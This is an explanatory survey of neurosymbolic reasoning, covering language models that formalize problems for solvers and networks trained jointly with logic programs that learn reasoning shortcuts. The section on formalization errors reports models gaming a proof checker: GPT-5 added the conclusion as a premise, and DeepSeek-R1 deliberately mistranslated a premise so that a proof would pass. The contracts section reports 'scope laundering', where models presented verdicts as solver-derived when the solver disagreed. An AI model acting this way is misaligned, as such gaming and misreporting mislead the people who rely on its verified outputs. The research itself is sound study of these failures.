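1. A language model reads the problem and writes it in a formal language. Its prompt explains the grammar and includes a few worked examples.
2. A solver derives an answer from what the model wrote.
3. If the solver reports an error, the model receives the faulty formula and the error message, and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.
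4. An interpreter puts the result into words. Fixed rules are enough for "true" or "false", but a language model may have to turn "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into "the convertible is the oldest".

Logic-LM uses four formal languages, each with its own solver. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the language model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and translates "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" as blue_book > yellow_book. A constraint solver then searches for positions that satisfy all the clues. For general statements, the model writes first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists", and a theorem prover tries to prove or refute the conclusion.

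The third step repairs grammar much better than meaning. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, it raised the executable share of GPT-4's formalizations from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the share of executable ones that gave the right answer stayed at about 80%. A solver can detect a malformed formula, but not a well-formed one that means the wrong thing. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a well-formed constraint that put two people in the wrong order.

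When a formalization didn't run, Logic-LM fell back on a chain of thought. On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formalizations ran before repair, so about two-thirds of the answers in the main comparison didn't use the solver. A user who relies on the solver's guarantee therefore has to know which answers came from the solver.

### Votes, constraints and plans

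*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into logic ten times. A theorem prover runs every translation, and the system discards those with syntax errors and takes the most common answer from the rest. Repeating the translation protects against occasional slips, such as a missing bracket or a predicate (the name of a property or relation) that changes halfway through, but it doesn't help if all ten translations leave out the same fact.

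In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model writes only the constraints, and the solver works out how to solve them. If two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, the model writes x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the solver finds that x is 2 and y is 1. In the rival approach, the model writes a program that calculates the answer step by step, so the model has to do the algebra itself and may get it wrong.

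SatLM's solver can also detect when a formula is invalid, when the constraints contradict each other (as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do), and when several answers fit (as with x = y + 1 and x > 0). The system can decline to answer in all three cases, whereas an ordinary program usually reveals only the first.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to planning. A human expert writes a file that says which actions exist, when each is possible and what it changes. The language model writes a second file with the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A planner searches for a sequence of actions, and the language model translates the plan back into English. For a task with five blocks, GPT-4 at first invented a predicate called "empty" and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. Adding one worked example to the prompt fixed both mistakes. Across seven types of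 task, the system solved no tasks without such an example, but with one it solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks.

### Changes since 2023

These four systems prompted general-purpose models that had no special training in formalization. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) instead trains the translator, using a verifier's verdicts as the reward. It translates requirements about the order of events, such as "the alarm sounds until someone resets it". *VeriTrans* (2026) describes a small fine-tuned translator in a pipeline that can reproduce each run exactly, which helps with later audits. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points to two systems from 2025, Aristotle and CaRing, that formalize the intermediate reasoning as well as the problem, so that a program can catch errors partway through.

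Language models can now also write the proof. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The results passed the checker 87–99% of the time. Researchers who tried this with GPT-4 in 2024 got a successful proof only 10–15% of the time.

Researchers have applied agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, to whole programs. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes agents that translate a program and its specification into a language with a verifier, then propose proof steps for the verifier to check. The paper uses the term "formal program reasoning" instead of "verification" because not all the translations have formal guarantees, and it leaves users to review the translations.

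### Does Ana speak French?

A short problem shows what a solver adds, and what it can't check:

Every employee in Paris speaks French. Ana works in Paris. Does she speak French?

Most people would say yes. A literal formalization contains two statements:

∀x (employee_in(x, Paris) → speaks(x, French))

works_in(Ana, Paris)

where ∀x means "for every x". The solver first assumes that Ana doesn't speak French and looks for a contradiction. There is none, because she could work in Paris without being an employee there. It then assumes that she does speak French, and finds no contradiction in that either. So it returns "unknown".

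The gap is easy to find because the rule needs employee_in and the facts contain only works_in. To get a "yes", someone has to add a third statement:

∀x (works_in(x, Paris) → employee_in(x, Paris))

The solver's trace now goes from "Ana works in Paris" to "Ana is an employee in Paris" by the new statement, and from there to "Ana speaks French" by the original rule. This makes the reasoning more transparent, because a reader can see that the new statement isn't in the text and can object that Ana may be self-employed. A language model that simply answered "yes" would probably have made the same assumption without mentioning it.

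LINC ran into the same problem in practice. Given "when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book *Walden*", the prover couldn't conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas left out the fact that Harry was a person. Such omissions made LINC less likely to answer "true" or "false". With GPT-4 on FOLIO, 93% of its "true" and "false" answers were correct, compared with 81% for a chain of thought, but it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for a chain of thought.

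The trace exposes the assumption only if the translation is literal. Suppose the model uses works_in for both sentences:

∀x (works_in(x, Paris) → speaks(x, French))

The solver now returns "yes" at once, and the trace has no extra line to question. The assumption is still there, hidden in the choice of predicate, and a reader will notice it only by comparing the formula with the original sentence.

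The trace therefore guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statements, but not that those statements match the text, and it doesn't show why the model wrote them. A model might merge "employee in" and "works in" because it identified them as equivalent, because it was copying an example in its prompt, or because it had already reached the answer "yes".

### Errors in the formal statements

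Kim and colleagues sort formalization errors into four groups, which the table applies to Ana.

| Error | Example | Solver's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistranslation | "Everyone who speaks French is an employee in Paris" | Unknown |
| Fabrication | "Ana speaks French" added as a fact | Yes, with no reasoning |
| Omission | "Everyone speaks French", with the condition left out | Yes |
| Contradiction | "Ana doesn't work in Paris" added as a fact | Anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction |

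They tested whether models would use such errors to get a proof accepted. They found no systematic cheating when a model wrote everything in one pass. The models usually reported failure when asked to prove something that didn't follow from the premises, even if the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

The result was different when the task was split into two stages, so that the model first wrote the premises and the conclusion and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. A program can easily detect these additions by comparing the two stages.

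DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, a premise gave the place where someone had won, and the conclusion gave the event. The model wrote in its reasoning that treating the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then translated it that way. This is the same mistake as using works_in for both sentences about Ana, and comparing the two stages doesn't reveal it.

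The low rate of cheating in one pass may also be an underestimate. Kim and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and it missed a case where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

### A test on real contracts

Legal documents leave much more unstated than puzzles written for logic tests do. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) tested formalization on ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a claim about it. The label is "entailment" if the passage and the claim's negation can't both be true, "contradiction" if the passage and the claim can't both be true, and "neutral" otherwise.

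The original labels reflected how people normally read a contract, so the researchers relabelled 400 examples by these strict definitions. They changed 71 from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral", and made 20 other changes. They then added variants that supplied a missing assumption, for a total of 610 examples.

Some of the strict labels are debatable. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The researchers labelled the claim that this may include spoken information as "neutral", although speaking is surely a way of disclosing information. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and they mostly disagreed over whether a claim was "entailed" or "neutral".

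The study compared three setups. In the first, a language model classified the claim directly, with either a simple or a more structured prompt. In the second, the model translated the passage and claim into logic, and a prompt told it to classify them by running a solver. The answer still came from the model. In the third, the researchers ran the logic through Z3, a widely used solver. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 48%.

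| Accuracy | Direct, simple prompt | Direct, structured prompt | Model reasons over the logic | Z3 runs the logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Three of the five models did best when they reasoned over the logic themselves, which Wang and colleagues give as their general conclusion. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the simple prompt. Claude's accuracy with the Z3 solver implies that 25.5% of its answers were wrong, but the paper's breakdown by type of error adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Claude did best with the solver.

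The study found three main failures:

- **Scope laundering.** The model reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if a solver had derived it, but Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without invalid inputs.
- **Implicit constraint blindness.** Z3 found a correct entailment or contradiction in the formulas and the model missed it. This was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.
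- **Program synthesis failures.** The model wrote code that Z3 couldn't run. After three rounds of repair, the code was still invalid for 28.7% of examples with Llama and 23.6% with DeepSeek, but for none with Claude.

The models also invented premises. When translating a clause that required a party to return materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement.

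### Accurate but unfaithful

Z3 always follows the formulas, even when they are wrong. Suppose the text about Ana had said "Everyone who works in Paris speaks French", and the model wrote employee_in for the rule but works_in for the fact. The right answer is "yes", but the formulas don't support it, so Z3 returns "unknown". The language model uses the English meanings of the two names, treats them as equivalent and answers "yes". Its answer is marked correct but doesn't follow from the formulas it displays.

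The errors in *Know Your Limits* fit this explanation. GPT-OSS with Z3 labelled 18.1% of examples neutral when they were entailed, and 8.2% entailed when they were neutral. With the simple prompt, the second error was more common, at 17.4% compared with 6.5% for the first. The solver missed conclusions because the formulas left out necessary information, while the model filled in missing information when it shouldn't have. Code that didn't run lowered the solver's scores further.

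A lawyer who read the model's formulas beside its verdict would reasonably assume that the verdict came from the formulas. If it didn't, the formulas are a misleading explanation, and arguably worse than none. A developer can easily fix scope laundering by running the solver and showing its actual output, but making the formulas match the contract is much harder.

### Checking the translation

One way to check a formalization is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula into English without seeing the original, and formalizes that translation. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model works out which of the three steps failed, and the system repairs that step.

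In a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of rules without repair, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude Opus 4.6 did every step, repair raised agreement to about 85% in both areas. GPT-5.2 was worse at finding the faulty step because it nearly always picked the first one. When Claude took over only that task, agreement on GPT-5.2's translations reached 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

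Two formulas can match, and so pass the solver's test, even when both mistranslate the original rule. If the first translation of the Paris rule leaves out "in Paris", the back-translation will be "Every employee speaks French", the second formula will match the first, and the rule will pass despite the error. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. It found a contradiction or no clear relation for about 16% of the rules that passed the test and 29% of those that failed. These percentages are rough because that model also makes mistakes.

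*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this by comparing the model's formula with readings from a hand-built grammar of English. The grammar can produce several readings of one sentence. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts a formula equivalent to either reading. If the grammar can't handle a sentence, or the search is incomplete, the system gives no verdict.

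When FOL-Proof screened translations before they reached a solver, every answer the combined system gave was correct. Its feedback also helped models repair rejected formulas. They succeeded 4.8% of the time without the feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they also saw the closest reading from the grammar, though much of the translation then came from the grammar. Three of the four benchmarks were established sets of reasoning problems, which are much simpler than contracts. This kind of check also can't supply missing knowledge. It should accept the literal formalization about Ana, and the solver would still return "unknown".

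Repeated translation, as in LINC, has a limit that Li and colleagues express mathematically. Let β be the share of questions on which a model's translations tend to contain the same mistake. If k independent translations vote, and the system answers only when there is a majority, then

chance of a wrong answer ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

where δ is how far the chance of a correct translation exceeds one half on the other questions. If β is 5% and δ is 0.3, the bound is about 22% for 10 translations and 5% for 50. More votes can't push it below 5%, because they don't correct a mistake that the translations share.

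### Limiting what the model may write

LLM+P already restricted the model by having a human write the rules for actions. CPUNeSy is built around such restrictions. The model may propose both facts and if-then rules, but a gate is meant to reject any proposed fact that the system should derive from its rules. If the rules lead from works_in to employee_in and from there to speaks, the model may write that Ana works in Paris, but not that she is an employee there or that she speaks French. This restriction blocks what GPT-5 did when it added the conclusion as a premise, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading the text and writing that Ana works in Paris when she works in Lyon.

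CPUNeSy therefore adds two checks. The model translates each question twice, and the system answers only if the results agree. In some tasks, a language model also compares the facts with the source text.

Li and colleagues measured these parts separately. On 240 legal questions that each needed two to four steps, a solver with a single unrestricted translation got 237 right. The restricted system with two translations answered 233 correctly and gave no answer to the other seven. The difference in overall accuracy was too small to be meaningful. The restrictions mainly led the system to withhold a few answers that would have been wrong, and took about twice the computation. In these runs, instructions in the prompt were the only limit on which facts the model could write. The researchers tested the gate afterwards by inserting forbidden conclusions into the recorded translations.

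In a test on ContractNLI with DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers passed the agreement check. The comparison with the source text removed 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With a model called Seed, it removed more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128). The language model that makes the comparison can misread the text in the same way as the translator, which may explain why most of the wrong answers were not removed.

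None of these checks can determine whether an unstated assumption is acceptable. Another version of *Know Your Limits* identifies the lack of a clear boundary between valid inferences and unjustified assumptions as the main difficulty, ahead of hallucination. Wang and colleagues propose leaving the decision to a lawyer. The solver would find the smallest set of extra statements that would change its answer from "neutral", and the lawyer would accept or reject them. In Ana's case, the lawyer would decide whether everyone who works in Paris counts as an employee there. The researchers haven't tested this, and it would work only if the formulas were literal enough to show that the assumption was missing.

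## When a network and a logic program are trained together, do the symbols keep their meaning?

A lawyer can check a language model's formulas against the contract they came from, but a photograph has no words to check against. A network has to produce the symbols from the image before a program can reason with them. Developers often train the network using only labels for the program's final answers, because labeling every concept in every image is expensive. This training improves the answers, but it doesn't directly require each symbol to match the concept it is named after.

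### Learning digits from sums

The best-known system for joint training is DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018. It builds on ProbLog, a version of the logic language Prolog in which facts can have probabilities, and lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. In its standard test, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must add them. A programmer writes the rule for addition, and the training labels give only the sums, so the network has to learn to recognize the digits from the sums.

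Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. It gives the second image 0.7 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 1. Two pairs add up to 3, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

A sum of 2 has a probability of 0.24, and a sum of 4 has 0.14. If the label is 3, the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. The pair (1, 2) accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62, or about 90%, so training reduces the loss by raising the probability of a 1 in the first image from 0.8 towards 0.9, and the probability of a 2 in the second from 0.7 towards 0.9. Over thousands of pairs, the network can learn to recognise digits without labels for individual digits.

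Semantic loss uses the same calculation, but only during training. DeepProbLog also applies the rule when the finished system runs, so a user can trace a sum back to the digits. Marra and colleagues add that the user can correct a misread digit, and developers can use the correction to train the network further.

### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

DeepProbLog accounts for every combination of digits that gives the answer, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of images. Two images have 100 possible pairs of digits. Five images have 100,000 combinations, of which 6,000 add up to 22. Like Semantic Probabilistic Layers, DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a circuit, which can become too large.

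Scallop, a later system built on the logic language Datalog, saves computation by keeping only the *k* most likely proofs of each answer. A proof is a set of facts that leads to the answer, such as "the first digit is 1 and the second is 2". With *k* = 1, Scallop would give a sum of 3 a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.62, and training would push the network all the way towards (1, 2) without allowing for (2, 1). The probabilities of the three possible sums would add to only 0.94. A larger *k* brings the results closer to DeepProbLog's but takes more computation.

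Abductive learning avoids these sums. It looks for a combination of concepts that gives the right answer and is close to the network's current guess, then trains the network on that combination as if a person had labelled it. If the network reads both images as 1 and the label is 3, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally close, and the method may pick the wrong one.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

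DeepProbLog can make the same mistake. Suppose the network had started with the digits swapped, giving a probability of 0.8 to a 2 in the first image and 0.7 to a 1 in the second. The probability of a sum of 3 would still be 0.62, and training would make both wrong readings more probable.

The driving network whose "red light" output also covers pedestrians has the same kind of fault. The table shows its outputs in every situation and the resulting action under both the original rule and the emergency rule for ambulances.

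| In the scene | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | Original rule | Emergency rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | no | no | go | go |
| Red light | no | yes | stop | go |
| Pedestrian | no | yes | stop | go (wrong) |
| Both | no | yes | stop | go (wrong) |

Every answer under the original rule is right, so the error won't appear in the training results or in a test on similar roads. More images won't expose it either, because the table already covers every possible situation.

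The error can also spread to new concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a developer who continues training this network on a task with stop signs. Since a stop sign also means "stop", the network may merge it with its already muddled concept of "red light".

### Counting the shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is possible whenever several assignments of the concepts satisfy the rules and the labels equally well. Marconato and colleagues turn this into a count. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(*g*) be the combination that the network reports for it. An assignment α fits if

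rule(α(*g*)) = rule(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of assignments that fit, minus one for the correct assignment. Under the driving rule, only "neither" gives "go", so the network must label it correctly. The other three situations all give "stop", and the network can label each as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts. If ten situations shared an answer, they would contribute a factor of 10¹⁰.

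This count assumes that the network always outputs the same combination for the same situation. A network can also spread probability over several combinations, but in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, shortcuts of this kind exist only if definite ones do. Switching to a different framework doesn't help either. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all have the same definite shortcuts on a given task, because they apply the rule in the same way once the concepts are certain.

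Four factors determine how many assignments fit:

- **Knowledge.** Suppose the label were the number 2 × pedestrian + red light, instead of "stop" or "go". The four situations would give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label would reveal exactly one situation and there would be no shortcuts.
- **Data.** If the only training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes this shortcut and every other one. The first fixes the reading of 5, and the rest follow.
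- **Loss.** Developers can add a penalty if the network can't redraw an image from its concepts. This discourages it from reading both 2 and 5 as 4, because one concept can't produce two different drawings. But a network that merely swaps two digits can still redraw both.
- **Architecture.** Developers can apply one digit recogniser to each image separately. If it reads some digit *d* as *c*, then two images of *d* give *c* + *c*, which equals the label *d* + *d* only if *c* = *d*.

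The last argument means that full digit addition has no shortcuts for a shared recogniser, so DeepProbLog's standard test is an unusually easy case. A small change to the rule brings shortcuts back. If the task is to report whether exactly one of two bits is 1, a shared recogniser can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 without changing any answer. To use a shared recogniser on street scenes, developers would first have to cut out each object for the network to process separately, and the program that does the cutting makes its own mistakes.

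### Measuring the concepts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks on which shortcuts are known to exist. The tasks come with concept labels for checking what a network has learned, and most have a program that generates new test images, including ones for changed rules.

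The main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of images labelled "red light" that really show one, and recall is the share of red lights that the network labels as such. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a network labels 50 images "red light", 40 of them correctly, and there are 80 red lights in total, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Bortolotti and colleagues computed F1 for every class and averaged the results, separately for the final answers and the concepts.

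In even-odd addition, each training pair contains two even or two odd digits, and only certain pairs appear. In an example from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the training set contains only 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, so a network can read the first pair as 3 + 3 and the second as 5 + 5 and still get both sums right. In Kand-Logic, the system sees several pictures of coloured shapes and decides whether they follow the same pattern. For example, they might all contain three different colours, or exactly two matching shapes. Colour and shape play the same part in the rule, so a network can confuse them. The driving task uses computer-generated street scenes.

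The table gives the F1 score for the answers, then for the concepts. The last column gives the score for the answers when the emergency rules apply.

| System | Even-odd addition | Kand-Logic | Driving | Emergency driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
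| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got most of the sums right but misread nearly all the digits. It used only about half of the ten digits, so it was merging digits as well as swapping them. Its trace would have shown correct additions of digits that weren't in the images.

The comparison with ordinary networks is more damaging to DeepProbLog. These networks have no named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted some afterwards by searching the embeddings for matching directions. This method is noisy, but the extracted concepts were about as accurate as DeepProbLog's named concepts on even-odd addition and slightly more accurate on Kand-Logic.

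Under the emergency rules, both neurosymbolic systems lost less performance than the ordinary network. The network that used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, did better than either. Starting with a good representation of the images may therefore matter more than having explicit rules when the task changes in this way.

rsbench also includes a program that counts shortcuts before training. Given every possible example, it found 6 suitable assignments for a rule that is true when three bits are all 1, and 24 for a rule that is true when an odd number of them are. With a single training example, the second figure rose to 192. A developer can use such counts to see that a task needs more data or a stricter rule before spending anything on training.

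### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, also predicts named concepts and computes its answer from them. It typically learns a simple weighted sum of the concepts instead of using a rule that a person wrote. Developers usually train its concepts on labelled examples. A doctor could see that a model had reported "bone spur", change this to "no bone spur" and watch the answer change.

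In rsbench, these models had the best concepts on all three tasks, but they were also the only systems given concept labels: 100 examples for even-odd addition, 20 for Kand-Logic and about 700 for driving. Their answers on Kand-Logic and driving were the worst of the five systems. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum being too simple for the rules.

A model that learns the rule as well as the concepts can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a model has to report whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data includes every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answers on the training data, 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For the missing kind of pair, it gives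 −1 instead of 1. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut, and warn that concept labels alone may not prevent it, because a model with accurate concepts can still learn the wrong rule.

Language models have a similar problem. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models had to invent both the concepts and a program for a task. Some of the concepts had little to do with the input, but the programs were still highly accurate.

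### Robustness and calibration

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested whether joint training makes a system more dependable in other ways. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, they compared Scallop models with ordinary networks that processed the input in the same way but also had to learn the reasoning. They made tiny changes to the input, calculated to cause wrong answers, and measured how much of its accuracy each system lost. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. If a system is 90% confident about each of 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.2.

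Each cell gives the ordinary network first and Scallop with *k* = 3 second.

| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy lost under attack | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two digits | 98.4% / 98.6% | 8.0% / 4.5% | 0.012 / 0.012 |
| Adding five digits | 28.3% / 96.3% | 99.1% / 10.4% | 0.345 / 0.030 |
| Objects in photographs | 77.2% / 71.3% | 97.2% / 94.3% | 0.127 / 0.164 |
| Types of leaf | 86.3% / 81.8% | 60.0% / 70.5% | 0.066 / 0.075 |
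| Spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8% | 66.4% / 86.9% | 0.047 / 0.084 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% / 73.4% | 71.3% / 99.0% | 0.036 / 0.038 |

Scallop did much better than the ordinary network at adding five digits, partly because a programmer had given Scallop the rule for addition. The ordinary network had to learn addition from examples in which very small and very large sums were rare. Outside arithmetic, the rules brought little benefit. For photographs, Scallop worked out the object from concepts such as "has wheels", but a plane's wheels may not be visible in an image of it in flight.

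Scallop's largest calibration errors were also usually larger than the ordinary network's, even where its average error was as low. The researchers attribute this partly to the missing proofs, which make the probabilities of all the answers add up to less than 1.

The Pathfinder task, which is to decide whether a path joins two dots in an image, connects these results to shortcuts. The Scallop model's network outputs how likely each of the 1,024 pixels is to be a dot and which neighbouring pixels are connected, and a program then looks for a path. When the researchers plotted these outputs over the images, they found the same small pattern in the same place every time, wherever the real dots were. The network encoded its answer by switching one imaginary dot on and off. The Scallop model was about as accurate as the ordinary network, but it lost 99% of its accuracy under attack, while the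 ordinary network lost 71%.

The named concepts let the researchers catch the shortcut by looking at a picture. The evidence that the shortcut caused the vulnerability is weaker, because Scallop was also easier to attack on leaves and spoken words, where the researchers report no shortcut. To isolate the cause, they would have to attack the same Scallop model with and without the shortcut.

### Labels, extra tasks and extra rules

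The most direct remedy is to label concepts. In the worst case, developers have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and take shortcuts on the others. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images, has only 16,082 training images, but its 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million combinations. A pretrained vision model could supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong.

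Developers can also add a rule that treats two concepts differently, such as a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. If the training data includes pedestrians at green lights, the network can then no longer label those pedestrians as red lights. This takes little effort if an expert can think of such a rule, but some tasks, such as addition, have fixed rules, so developers can't add one.

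Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest combining addition with multiplication, and claim that for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets both right, because order doesn't affect sums or products. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the swap. Extra tasks have removed the shortcuts in digit benchmarks, but each task needs its own labels, and it can be hard to find a natural set of tasks that rules out every shortcut.

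### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia label only a few examples of each concept, or even just one, and average their embeddings to get a prototype. The network then calculates the probability of each concept for a new image from the image's distance to each prototype. If the squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 4 from the prototype for "5", the probabilities are in the ratio e⁻¹ : e⁻⁴, or about 95% to 5%. Training on the rules still moves the embeddings, but the prototypes make it harder for the embedding of a 3 to drift to where a 5 should be.

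They compared this with other remedies on even-odd addition. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Redrawing the images | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spreading predictions over all digits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labelling every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three of these | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
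| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled images improved DeepProbLog as much as the other three remedies combined. On Kand-Logic, prototypes raised its concept score from 0.25 to 0.94. Most of that gain came from the labels, since DeepProbLog reached 0.91 without prototypes when its network was trained on the same images and altered copies of them before joint training. On even-odd addition, the same pretraining reached only 0.55, so the prototypes themselves made a large difference there.

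DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method also assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for everything that could obstruct a road.

On the real dashcam images, 126 labelled examples raised DeepProbLog's concept score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied by more than that increase. But the network merged fewer concepts. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. On this dataset, four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, failed to remove all the shortcuts, and nobody had evaluated the other six.

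### Showing the uncertainty

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least warn users about it. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to use different concepts. One might label every reason to stop a "red light" and another might label it a "pedestrian". For an image of a pedestrian, their average probability is 0.5 for each concept, which shows the user that neither is reliable. The networks agree on green lights, so the average for that concept stays close to 0 or 1.

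A single network that treats its concepts as independent can't express this kind of doubt. If it gives both "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75. Training penalises this drop, so it favours a network that is confident in one wrong concept over one that is unsure. BEARS avoids the problem because each of its networks predicts "stop" with certainty. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, which neurosymbolic systems don't have to make. DeepProbLog, for instance, can express concepts that depend on a shared cause.

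BEARS typically needs five to ten networks, so training takes more compute. It doesn't remove the shortcuts, but developers can use its uncertainty to decide which concepts to label, so they need fewer labels. NeSyDM, a newer method, gets similar or better results from one network that fills in the concepts step by step.

### Checking the rules before training

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to check whether a set of rules allows only one meaning for each concept. Suppose a network has four outputs, A, B, C and D, which should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules state that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. If a person labels A as 0, D must be 3 and only two assignments remain. If the person also labels B as 1, only the correct assignment remains.

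Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss other ways for the symbols to change meaning. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules state only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two breaks a rule, but the network can read 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0 without breaking any.

The check requires no training or images, and when it finds a shortcut, a second program adds fixed meanings one at a time until no shortcut is left. The check takes little compute for small rule sets, but Takemura and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their analysis concentrates on one-to-one assignments, so it would miss a "red light" output that covers both lights and pedestrians unless the user has the solver search for merged concepts too. A finding of no shortcuts applies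 to the rules and an ideal network, and a real network that makes mistakes on its training task can still misidentify concepts.

### Names and meanings

Marra and colleagues made shared meaning a condition for calling neurosymbolic models interpretable by design, and they treat it as one of the field's two main challenges, alongside the amount of computation required. The condition is reasonable, but the rsbench results show that a system can fall far short of it while its answers look good.

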